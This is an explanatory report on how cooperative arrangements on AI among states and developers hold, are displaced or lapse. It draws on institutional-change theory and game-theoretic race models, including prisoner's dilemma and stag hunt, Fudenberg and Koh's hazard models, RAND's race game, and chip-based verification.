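# How cooperative arrangements on AI among states and developers hold, are displaced and unravel

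## What these arrangements are, and what it means for one to displace another

States and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete with one another but also restrain one another through laws, treaties, accords, shared promises and standing talks, all of which this report calls arrangements. A moderating arrangement is one whose main effect is to keep a rivalry slower or safer than it would otherwise be. The main rivalries over AI are between the United States and China and among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A party to either rivalry can race, which means developing AI at full speed, or pace, which means developing it no faster than safety work advances.

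Most of these arrangements are only a few years old, and governments and companies are already revising, replacing and abandoning them. Whether rivalry gets worse when one disappears depends partly on how much it constrained the parties and partly on what they could gain by racing.

### What binds the parties, and whom it binds

Laws are the firmest of these arrangements. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, binds companies that place AI systems on the European market, wherever they are headquartered.

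A treaty binds states only after enough of them ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Because the EU is not a member, at least three member states must still ratify. Until the convention takes effect, general treaty law requires signatories only to avoid acts that would defeat its object and purpose. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarises, calls this "expressive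 hard law", a binding form that so far works mainly as a signal.

Only reputation backs a public promise. In November 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Companies make such promises too, as when six technology executives signed a White House accord with Trump in September 2026.

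The loosest arrangement is regular dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that by November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing a direct channel through which either side could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. Neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

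The AI Act binds companies, and the promise between Trump and Xi binds governments. The Council of Europe convention would reach both, but it would reach companies only through the states that join. Each of those states must deal with the risks that private companies create but may choose how, so the convention can bind companies more tightly in some countries than in others. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU will apply the convention's principles to companies through the AI Act, Norway will apply them to private actors as they stand, and Ukraine undertakes only to "take other appropriate measures".

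### Four ways in which rules change

A rule can lose its effect without anyone repealing it. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2005 book on the economies of rich democracies, Streeck and Thelen criticized scholars for understating how much institutions were changing or dismissing every change as a minor adjustment. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* took four types of change from that chapter (displacement, layering, drift and conversion) and explained when to expect each.

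Displacement is the removal of existing rules and the introduction of new ones. It can be sudden, as in a revolution, or slow, when new rules compete with the old and people switch to them one by one. Mahoney and Thelen's example of the slow kind is the advance of market institutions in China and Cuba against state-controlled ones. So a displaced rule may lose its legal force, or keep it but no longer bind in practice. The clearest case in AI is still an attempt. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that Trump wants to prevent individual American states from regulating AI and to have a single national policy instead.

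Layering adds a new rule on top of an old one or beside it, and both apply. People who want change often choose it because they lack the power to remove the old rule. Mahoney and Thelen write that social democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary private ones. Additions can accumulate until the original rule no longer has its intended effect. The EU's handling of the Council of Europe convention is a more benign example, since it places the treaty's principles on top of the AI Act and leaves the Act unchanged. A voluntary safety code beside a binding law could undermine the law if regulators came to accept the code as good enough.

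In drift, the text of a rule stays the same but its effect changes, because circumstances change and nobody updates the rule. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party long declined to move parliamentary seats to the growing cities, so rural votes came to count for more without any change in the rules. American controls on chip exports can drift in the same way. A ban on selling advanced chips to Chinese buyers does less once those buyers can rent computing power in data centres abroad, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against such remote access, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Export controls are not arrangements in the sense above, because they restrain a rival and not the country that imposes them, but arrangements can drift too. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision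 to fire nuclear weapons. By the time Trump went to Beijing in 2026, analysts were more concerned with autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and AI-designed pathogens, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, and the 2024 agreement covered none of these.

Competitive drift, unlike drift in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, results from deliberate decisions. Rivals loosen their restraints step by step, each citing what the others do. Suppose that two companies both test new models for six weeks before release. If one cuts the period to four weeks because the other has done so, that is competitive drift. If both keep to six weeks while their models become far harder to test, the rule has drifted in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, without anyone deciding to change it.

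Conversion also leaves the text alone, but people deliberately put an old rule or body to a new use. The YMCA, which began with a mainly religious mission, became a general community organisation under new leaders. The dialogue on AI between the United States and China may be another example. China's commerce ministry says the two sides held it under their existing mechanism for trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent calls it a new dialogue, which would make it layering. If the AI talks are part of the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could end both. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, told the news agency AFP in May that handling chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

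Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, call these two types hidden faces of institutional change. The phrase fits because anyone who checks only whether a rule still formally exists will miss both.

Mahoney and Thelen expect the type of change to depend on whether a rule's defenders can block changes to it and how much discretion its enforcers have. If defenders can block change, challengers will add a layer to a strict rule, but let a rule that allows more discretion drift. If defenders cannot, challengers will displace a strict rule and convert a loose one. Amending a treaty usually takes the consent of the states the change would bind, which suggests that layering and drift are more likely. A vague promise with no enforcer is easier to convert.

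Mahoney and Thelen's scheme, however, fits domestic institutions better than international ones, because a state can often leave a treaty or let it expire. The scheme includes the removal of an old rule only when a new one replaces it, but agreements between rivals can also end without a replacement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor ready. An account of how arrangements end therefore has to include lapse as well as displacement.

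### Two games that an AI race might resemble

Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain why parties keep to a rule. In a simple example, two developers each decide once whether to pace or to race, without seeing the other's decision. The table gives one developer's score in each case, and a higher number is better.

| Outcome for a developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
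|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival paces | 5 | 3 |
| Both pace | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It paces and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the rival does. Against a rival that paces, a player gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. Against a rival that races, a player gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each if both had paced.

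The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Its payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma with the 5 and the 3 swapped, so racing alone is now worth less than pacing together. Each developer does best by doing what its rival does, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. If a developer thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing earns 5*p* on average and racing earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so pacing is better when *p* is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, pacing earns 3*p* and racing earns 4*p* + 1, so racing is better at every value of *p*.

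The threshold in the stag hunt rises with the prize for racing alone. If that prize goes from 3 to 4, pacing is worthwhile only if the developer thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to pace too. If the prize is 5, the developer would need to be certain.

Which arrangements help depends on which of the two games the parties are in. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a promise or a hotline achieves nothing, because even a developer that fully trusts its rival gains by racing. Only something that changes the payoffs helps, such as a fine or the prospect of meeting the same rival again. In a stag hunt, talk can be enough if it raises each side's confidence above the threshold. Losing an arrangement in a stag hunt does damage only if confidence falls below the threshold, so a replacement that keeps both sides reassured may work as well as the original.

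*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety, and each corresponds to something in the games. Trust is the probability *p*. The other four are a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for whoever cooperates alone, a small gain for whoever defects alone, and a heavy shared loss if everyone defects. If that last loss were so heavy that a developer did worse when both raced than when it was left behind, the 1 in the table would fall below 0. The prisoner's dilemma would then become a different game, in which the developer's best reply to a racing rival is to pace.

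Trump's description of the AI race at the signing of the accord points to the prisoner's dilemma. He said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", using his administration's term for AI, and that there would probably be no second place (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). He has also resisted calls to slow down on the ground that China would catch up (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). Askell and colleagues are less sure that coming first brings such a large prize. They note that latecomers to a market can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some studies find these advantages often outweigh the leader's. They add that the AI race may have no finishing line, so companies would have to keep defending any lead.

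Analysts also disagree about the dangers of racing. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already makes companies cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, and thinks that a faster and more open race might be steadier. Karl Mueller, also in the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Likewise, two governments whose true payoffs are those of a stag hunt will race anyway if each is convinced that the winner takes everything.

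### Does the loss of an arrangement cause rivalry, or the reverse?

The worry about losing arrangements assumes a sequence of events. A moderating arrangement holds for a while, until a new rule displaces it or it lapses. That leaves a gap, a matter on which nothing restrains the parties any longer, and each has less reason to expect restraint from the others. Rivalry then grows, either by escalation, as each side responds to the other's moves, or by competitive drift. Any of these steps may fail to happen. The new rule may restrain the parties as well as the old one did, or the old one may never have restrained anybody, in which case losing it would not increase rivalry.

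The opposite reading is that rivalry grows first and ends the arrangement, as governments that have come to fear each other stop renewing their agreements. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the think tank Chatham House in March 2026, come close to this view. They argue that competition between the United States and China has stalled talks on global AI governance, that better summits will not fix this, and that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons fits their account, since little further cooperation followed while China worked to narrow the American lead.

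The events of late 2026 fit this account less neatly. Washington tightened its limits on China's access to chips on 16 November, and by 20 November Bessent was announcing the agreement on human control of military AI, so rivalry and restraint grew in the same week. Still, the two governments give up little by agreeing to a promise and a warning channel. Wilkinson and colleagues consider enforceable agreement out of reach, and neither of these is enforceable.

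The order of events alone cannot show whether losing an arrangement causes rivalry or rivalry ends the arrangement, because parties that expect an agreement to end may start racing before it does. Both can also happen at once, with rivalry weakening an arrangement and the weaker arrangement increasing the rivalry. If the loss of an arrangement causes the harm, a good substitute that arrives in time should keep rivalry down, whereas if rivalry is the cause, the parties will refuse the substitute or ignore it. The best evidence comes from arrangements that ended for reasons unrelated to the rivalry. Such cases are rare outside the laboratory, where an experimenter can remove a rule at will. Agreements that lapse on an expiry date fixed years earlier come close, although governments on better terms would probably have renewed them.

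## When rivals hold back out of self-interest

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both developers race, but governments and companies face the same rivals repeatedly. A developer that races this year gives its rival a reason to race next year, and the prospect of retaliation can keep both holding back even without a court to enforce an agreement. Such an arrangement is self-enforcing, meaning no party gains by leaving it, given how the others would respond.

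### How much the future has to count

Game theorists use letters for the four payoffs, as the online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. In an AI race, a developer gets *T* (temptation) if it races while its rival paces, *R* (reward) if both pace, *P* (punishment) if both race, and *S* if it paces while its rival races. In the prisoner's dilemma above, *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0.

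Suppose two developers play this game repeatedly, neither knows which round will be the last, and each sees after every round what the other did. Both follow a rule called a grim trigger, under which each paces until anybody races and then races forever. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is how much a point in the next round is worth now. If *d* is 0.8, a point in the next round is worth 0.8 points now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.64.

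A developer that always paces gets 3 points in every round, which are worth 3/(1 − *d*) today. One that races gets 5 points now and 1 point in every later round, worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*) today. With *d* at 0.8, pacing is worth 15 and racing 9. With *d* at 0.4, pacing is worth 5 and racing about 5.7, so the developer races. In general, pacing is the better choice when

*R*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*), or, rearranged, *d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

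The numerator is what a cheater gains in the round when it cheats. The denominator is that gain plus what the cheater loses in each later round. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the fraction is 2/4, so restraint lasts only if rivals value the next round at least half as much as the present one.

The condition assumes that the game has no known end. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American think tank RAND, explain why restraint fails when both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a breach in that round, so both players race in it. Holding back in the round before it then can't protect future cooperation, so they race in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Treaties with expiry dates still often hold for years, since the parties may extend them and so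 do not know which round is the last.

Most arrangements have no fixed end but might stop at any time. Let *p* now stand for the probability that an arrangement survives from one round to the next. With probability 1 − *p*, something outside the two developers' control ends it, such as a new law that displaces it, and both then race for good. Racing forever brings each developer 1 point a round. Compared with that, pacing brings 2 extra points in each round the arrangement lasts. Each round further ahead, those points are multiplied by *d* because they come later and by *p* because the arrangement may have ended, so their expected total is 2/(1 − *pd*). Cheating brings 4 extra points, once. Pacing is therefore at least as good as cheating when *pd* is at least 0.5, and in general when *pd* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). If *d* is 0.8, *p* must be at least 0.625.

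An arrangement can therefore break down before its replacement arrives, because developers expect it to be displaced. Suppose both developers put *p* at 0.9, so *pd* is 0.72 and both pace. A legislature then starts to debate a new law, and both lower *p* to 0.6. Now *pd* is 0.48, and each does better by racing at once, although the old arrangement still applies in full and the new law may never pass. To an observer, the old arrangement would seem to have failed by itself.

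Confidence that a successor will take over can prevent this. Suppose there is a probability *q* that, if the old arrangement ends, an equally strict one with the same prospects replaces it without a gap. The chance that restraint continues is then *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. With *p* at 0.6, a *q* of about 0.06 is enough to keep both developers pacing. With *p* at 0.3, they need a *q* of about 0.46.

In the stag hunt, cheating on a rival that paces yields 3 (*T*), while pacing alongside it yields 5 (*R*), so cheating gains nothing even in the short run. The condition therefore holds for every *p* and *d*, and the prospect of displacement doesn't tempt either side to cheat on a pacing rival in the meantime. That prospect can still do harm by making each side doubt that the other will keep pacing.

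### A race against a moving safety threshold

Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are only illustrative. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg, an economist at MIT, and Andrew Koh, at Columbia, instead derive payoffs from an economic model. They wrote the paper in September, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower AI development. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe speed without government intervention, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

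Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. A firm at top speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time, and a firm that pauses keeps the capability it has. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate *g* between 0 and 1 that neither firm can influence. A firm is racing when it develops at speed 1 and pacing when it stays level with the threshold at speed *g*.

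The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, and there is none at or below it. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, which never falls and usually rises as the distance grows. A firm that stops advancing above the threshold continues to endanger both firms until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

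Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at the rate *a*, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at the rate *b* (alpha and beta in the paper). Since *a* is larger than *b*, both firms gain when they advance together. Development costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at the rate *r*.

Suppose the two firms start level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace forever, profits grow at the rate *g*(*a* − *b*) and are worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)) for each unit of present profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at *a* − *b*, but the firms pull away from the threshold and the hazard rises. Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard *h* as the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the true, changing hazard does. Racing together is then worth 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*). Pacing together is at least as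 good when *h* is no smaller than (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the extra growth in profits from racing.

The cutoff is higher for a firm that cannot influence its rival. Developing at speed 1 instead of *g* adds (1 − *g*)*a* to the growth of such a firm's profit, whatever its rival does. When the hazard is larger than that, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival will always race. This applies only to the leader because only the leader's capability determines the danger.

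Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. They look for equilibria, in which neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. They first consider strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. Their numerical example has *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What is an equilibrium |
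|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Above 1 | Pacing only |

"Pacing" here is a strategy that specifies what a firm does in every situation. Firms that are level with each other pace along the threshold, or pause if they are slightly above it. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader waits for it if that is worthwhile. If safety is very far behind, waiting is not worthwhile, and the leader races forever even under this strategy. An arrangement that comes late may therefore fail where an earlier one would have held.

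The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the region where both outcomes are possible. Pacing together is worth 0.4 (1/2.5), and racing together is worth about 0.345 (1/2.9). The paper's profit formula also gives the payoffs if each firm had to choose one permanent speed at the start, with the hazard constant at 0.9 above the threshold.

| Outcome for a firm | Value per unit of present profit |
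|---|---|
| It races and its rival paces | 0.417 |
| Both pace | 0.400 |
| Both race | 0.345 |
| It paces and its rival races | 0.256 |

The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, though a mild one, since a firm that races while its rival holds back gets only 0.017 more than if both held back. In the model, however, firms can change speed whenever they like and immediately see what the other does. If one firm starts to race, its rival soon does too, so the first firm ends up with 0.345 instead of 0.417.

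### How expectations settle the outcome

Firms in this model can use a grim trigger too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms starting level on the threshold can keep pacing forever if and only if pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. The threat to race is credible in that range because racing is a firm's best reply to a racing rival. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so the threat deters neither of them.

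Between the cutoffs, racing forever is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a small leader, whose capability of 0.20 is exactly on the threshold, and a rival with a capability of 0.10. The leader considers slowing to speed *g* while its rival races to catch up, which takes 0.2 units of time. During that time the leader's profit stays constant, because the growth from its own progress (2 × 0.5) offsets the loss from its rival's (1 × 1). If the rival keeps racing after catching up, the leader has to race again too. Slowing down then yields 0.3396 for each unit of the leader's initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout, so the leader does not slow down.

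If the rival paces after drawing level, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370, using the same formulas and the same profits, hazard and speed of safety. A leader who thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will then pace does better by slowing down.

As in the stag hunt, an arrangement can provide that confidence without changing any payoff. The effect of losing the arrangement depends on the size of the hazard. Below the lower cutoff, an accord without penalties never restrained the firms, so its end changes nothing. Above the upper cutoff, firms that are level on the threshold will pace even without an accord. Between the cutoffs, the end of an accord can turn pacing into racing simply because each firm now expects the other to race.

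A larger lead makes the slowdown harder to justify. If the leader in the example were more than about 0.29 ahead, instead of 0.10, slowing down at once would be worth less than racing forever, even if the rival were certain to pace after catching up. The lead is also essential in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that can each race or pause. There, a frontrunner may pause because it is in a strong position, whereas a laggard is tempted to cut corners to close the gap. The two findings are compatible, since a strong leader is able to pause but also has the most to lose if others draw level.

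One firm may be able to change expectations by itself. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm in the model convincingly commits to slower and safer development, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The researchers also find that in some circumstances firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative.

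### RAND's race game between two countries

Abraham and colleagues ask the same question about governments. They define AGI as AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse or war.

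A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2. When *c* is 1, a country gets 7 if it accelerates alone, 6 if both stay at the baseline, 5 if both accelerate and 3 if it alone stays at the baseline. When *c* is 3, these values become 5, 6, 3 and 1, so neither country wants to accelerate unless the other does.

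According to the essay on the prisoner's dilemma, a nuclear arms race fits that game and the AI race does not. Under RAND's inequality, anyone who makes that argument has to show that the shared danger exceeds the value of better odds of coming first. Trump's remark that there would probably be no second place implies a low *B*, which makes that harder to show.

In a repeated version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose both use a grim trigger and their returns before AGI do not depend on their pace. A country that accelerates improves its odds for only one round, because its rival accelerates from the next. But its breach makes the shared cost certain, whichever round AGI arrives in. The paper's condition for restraint is then that *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) times the probability that AGI arrives in the current round. If *c* is 1 and the gain, (0.5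 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), is 2, restraint holds while that probability is below one half. Restraint fails when AGI seems imminent because too little time remains to punish a breach, as when displacement seems imminent.

The RAND game and the Fudenberg and Koh model give different results when risk is very high. In RAND's game, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the cost *c* becomes, because one accelerating country already imposes the full cost on both and the other cannot avoid it by slowing down. In the Fudenberg and Koh model, a high enough hazard rules out perpetual racing, since a leader can lower the danger by slowing. The Fudenberg and Koh model is closer to the truth if the main danger comes from the most advanced system, but if it comes from any developer that neglects safety, RAND's game is closer and fear alone will not end a race.

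### How long a breach can stay hidden

Both models assume that each side sees what the other is doing, but AI companies develop models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore extend their model with a fixed delay *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. A capability affects profits and risk only once the firm deploys it. Rivals cannot see it until then, so a breach goes undetected for a period *L*, the detection lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag is *L*(1 − *g*) ahead when its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

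B(*L*) is the value of such a breach, and P(0) is the value of pacing together. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold at any lag. If it is between the cutoffs and never reaches the upper one, pacing can hold for lags up to the one at which B(*L*) = P(0). The paper does not calculate that longest lag for particular values. The figures below come from solving B(*L*) = P(0) with *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and a hazard that is constant above the threshold.

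| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |

With the hazard at 0.9, B(*L*) is 0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4*L*). With no lag, a breach is worth 0.345, the value of racing together. With a very long lag, it is worth 0.417, the value of racing beside a rival that never reacts. Pacing holds as long as e^(−2.4*L*) is at least 0.232, which is (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) for the payoffs in the table of fixed speeds. This is the condition from the repeated game, except that the discount factor now covers the time until detection instead of a round of fixed length, so slow detection weakens restraint in the same way as impatience.

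At a lower hazard of 0.6, both firms still prefer pacing together to racing together, but even a short secret sprint is worth the risk. An arrangement covering moderate dangers may therefore need faster inspection than one covering extreme dangers.

These lags are measured in the time a firm at top speed takes to gain one unit of capability, not in months or years, and the other numbers are only illustrative. If that unit of time were a year, a firm with a discount rate of 3 would value a dollar of next year's profit at about five cents. The lags can still be compared with each other, and raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable lag about seven times as long.

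Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms would benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by having evaluators from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, work inside the companies. By the same reasoning, if a rule that requires reports only at release replaces one that requires them during training, the detection lag grows, and restraint may fail even though the limits on development are just as strict. Faster detection does not guarantee restraint, because racing together is an equilibrium at every lag in the model.

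*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models firms that cannot resume development after stopping, and in this model a short lag does rule out endless racing. Advancing the technology is dangerous but having it is not, so both firms are safe once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, every equilibrium ends the race by a definite point. A firm left racing alone at that point would want to stop, so its rival can safely stop first.

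Slow news of a rival's stop can defeat this reasoning. In one example, stopping together is worth 10 times each firm's present profit and racing forever about 1.2 times, but racing forever becomes self-enforcing when news of a stop takes more than 15 time units on average to reach the rival. Until the news arrives, a firm that stops first loses ground, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing. Stopping together is still an equilibrium in that case, so slow news makes endless racing possible but not inevitable. The 15 units are the average delay beyond which no firm wants to stop first, whereas the 0.61 above is how long a breach can stay hidden before cheating becomes profitable.

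Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type of firm that will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. If trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop will rarely race forever.

Better monitoring can make rivals less likely to stop, unless it is very fast. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If each would be slow to learn that the other had stopped, the two can still agree to stop at the same moment, since waiting for proof would take too long. Once the average delay falls below about 2.3 time units, each prefers to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, and the agreement fails. A firm is better off stopping first only when the delay falls below about 0.56. An arrangement between deeply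 suspicious rivals might therefore work with a fixed date and little monitoring, or with very fast monitoring, but fail with monitoring of moderate speed.

### Inspection or enforcement built into chips

Inspection lets rivals discover a breach, but they then have to respond themselves. Another option is to make breaches technically difficult. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposed device that could do either. A special processor attached to each AI chip could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed, or block forbidden computations.

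In an agreement based on inspection, states use the device to show that they are following the agreed limits, and a state that stops doing so can expect the others to retaliate. In an agreement enforced by hardware, the chips block violations, for example by preventing the training of a model above a certain size that has not passed safety checks. The rules change only when all participating states, or a large share of them, cryptographically sign an update.

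Aarne and Petrie compare keeping an agreement with breaking it by giving the existing balance of power a value of 1 and losing the race, or a catastrophe, a value of 0. The expected value of breaking the agreement is the value of winning times the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the chance of winning after breaking it first. The agreement is stable if this product is below 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds as long as the state that breaks it first has less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2 and the risk of catastrophe is the same, the limit falls to about 56%, slightly above even odds.

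The result therefore depends on the size of the cheat's head start. If inspections enforce the limits, the other side can abandon them as soon as it detects the breach, so the cheat's chance of winning stays near one half. Hardware locks prevent ordinary breaches, but a state that finds a secret way around them gets a larger head start, because its rivals' chips still obey the rules after the rivals discover the breach. If changing the rules requires every state's signature, the cheat can keep its rivals bound by withholding its own.

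In the Fudenberg and Koh model, B(*L*) depends on how long the rival keeps pacing after a breach, either because it has not noticed or because it cannot yet respond. Suppose that detection takes 0.3 time units under either kind of agreement and that unlocking the chips takes another 0.4. With the hazard at 0.9, pacing survives under inspection, where the delay is 0.3, but not under hardware enforcement, where the total delay of 0.7 exceeds the limit of 0.61. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause agreement between two countries, similarly subtracts the delay in implementing a response from the time in which the lagging country can act.

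Inspection also has a weakness, because nothing locks the chips and a state can begin forbidden training on all of them as soon as the agreement fails. Under hardware enforcement, a state can leave only gradually, by producing new chips without the device, which gives others time to react. Aarne and Petrie nevertheless conclude that agreements based on inspection would probably be more stable, unless a very short burst of rule-breaking, perhaps a few hours, could bring a decisive advantage. In April 2025 they did not find that particularly plausible.

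Hardware locks, however, raise *p*, the chance that the arrangement survives, because a new government or a rival law cannot unlock the chips by itself. Either can end an agreement that relies on inspection as soon as the political will is gone. Inspection lets the parties respond to a breach sooner, so it is the better choice where they mainly fear secret cheating. If they mainly fear that the other side will change its mind, slowing its exit may matter more than retaliating quickly.

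Neither kind of agreement can restrain anyone unless the leader joins. A state that gives itself an 80% chance of winning an open race would value that race at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08 times the existing balance, and would stay out of the agreement. Aarne and Petrie note that the other side could offer it concessions, which in this example would have to be worth at least 8% of the existing balance.

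### What the models leave out

The main results above concern two players. Fudenberg and Koh extend their result for firms that see each other's moves immediately to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the rest will see it and stop in turn. They do not extend the results on delay and trust. Restraint is also harder to agree on with more players, and one that stays outside the agreement may undo the others' efforts.

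In the models, everyone also knows the risk and agrees on it. In the Fudenberg and Koh example, a firm prefers pacing together to racing together only if it puts the hazard above 0.5. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. The second firm values racing together at 0.417 and pacing together at 0.4, so it races, and the first firm then does best to race as well. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the limits of their game and stress that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the danger. Joint testing or shared incident reports could therefore sustain restraint without limiting anyone directly.

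No such assessment exists. Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. That is an overall probability, not a rate per unit of time, so it does not show which region the companies are in.

Whether rivals hold back also depends on what happens to the danger after development stops. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping removes it entirely, and in the September model it disappears once safety catches up. Fudenberg and Koh also discuss a case where the danger persists forever. Stopping then does not reduce the existing risk, so only a growing risk deters further development. A severe but constant risk cannot stop the race, and a higher background risk even prolongs it, because firms that may soon lose everything have less to protect.

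Firms in these models also consider only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would hold back more readily if they cared about the harm to society. A country that can shift part of the harm onto others would hold back less readily.

Finally, safety improves at a fixed speed in the September model, whatever the firms do. That speed, *g*, has a large effect. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values unchanged, pacing is the only equilibrium if *g* is 0.8 (cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.4), and racing is the only one if *g* is 0.05 (cutoffs of 0.95 and 1.9). An agreement to fund safety research could therefore achieve more than a promise to slow down. Companies are unlikely to fund enough of it separately, since each would pay the full cost of its own research but share the benefit with its rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* does model the effect of safety research, with verified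 research lengthening the time available for a response.

Slower development may also slow safety research. If researchers need the newest models to discover how those models fail, pacing would lower *g* as well as the firms' speed. The threshold would then rise more slowly, and the firms would have to slow down further to stay level with it.

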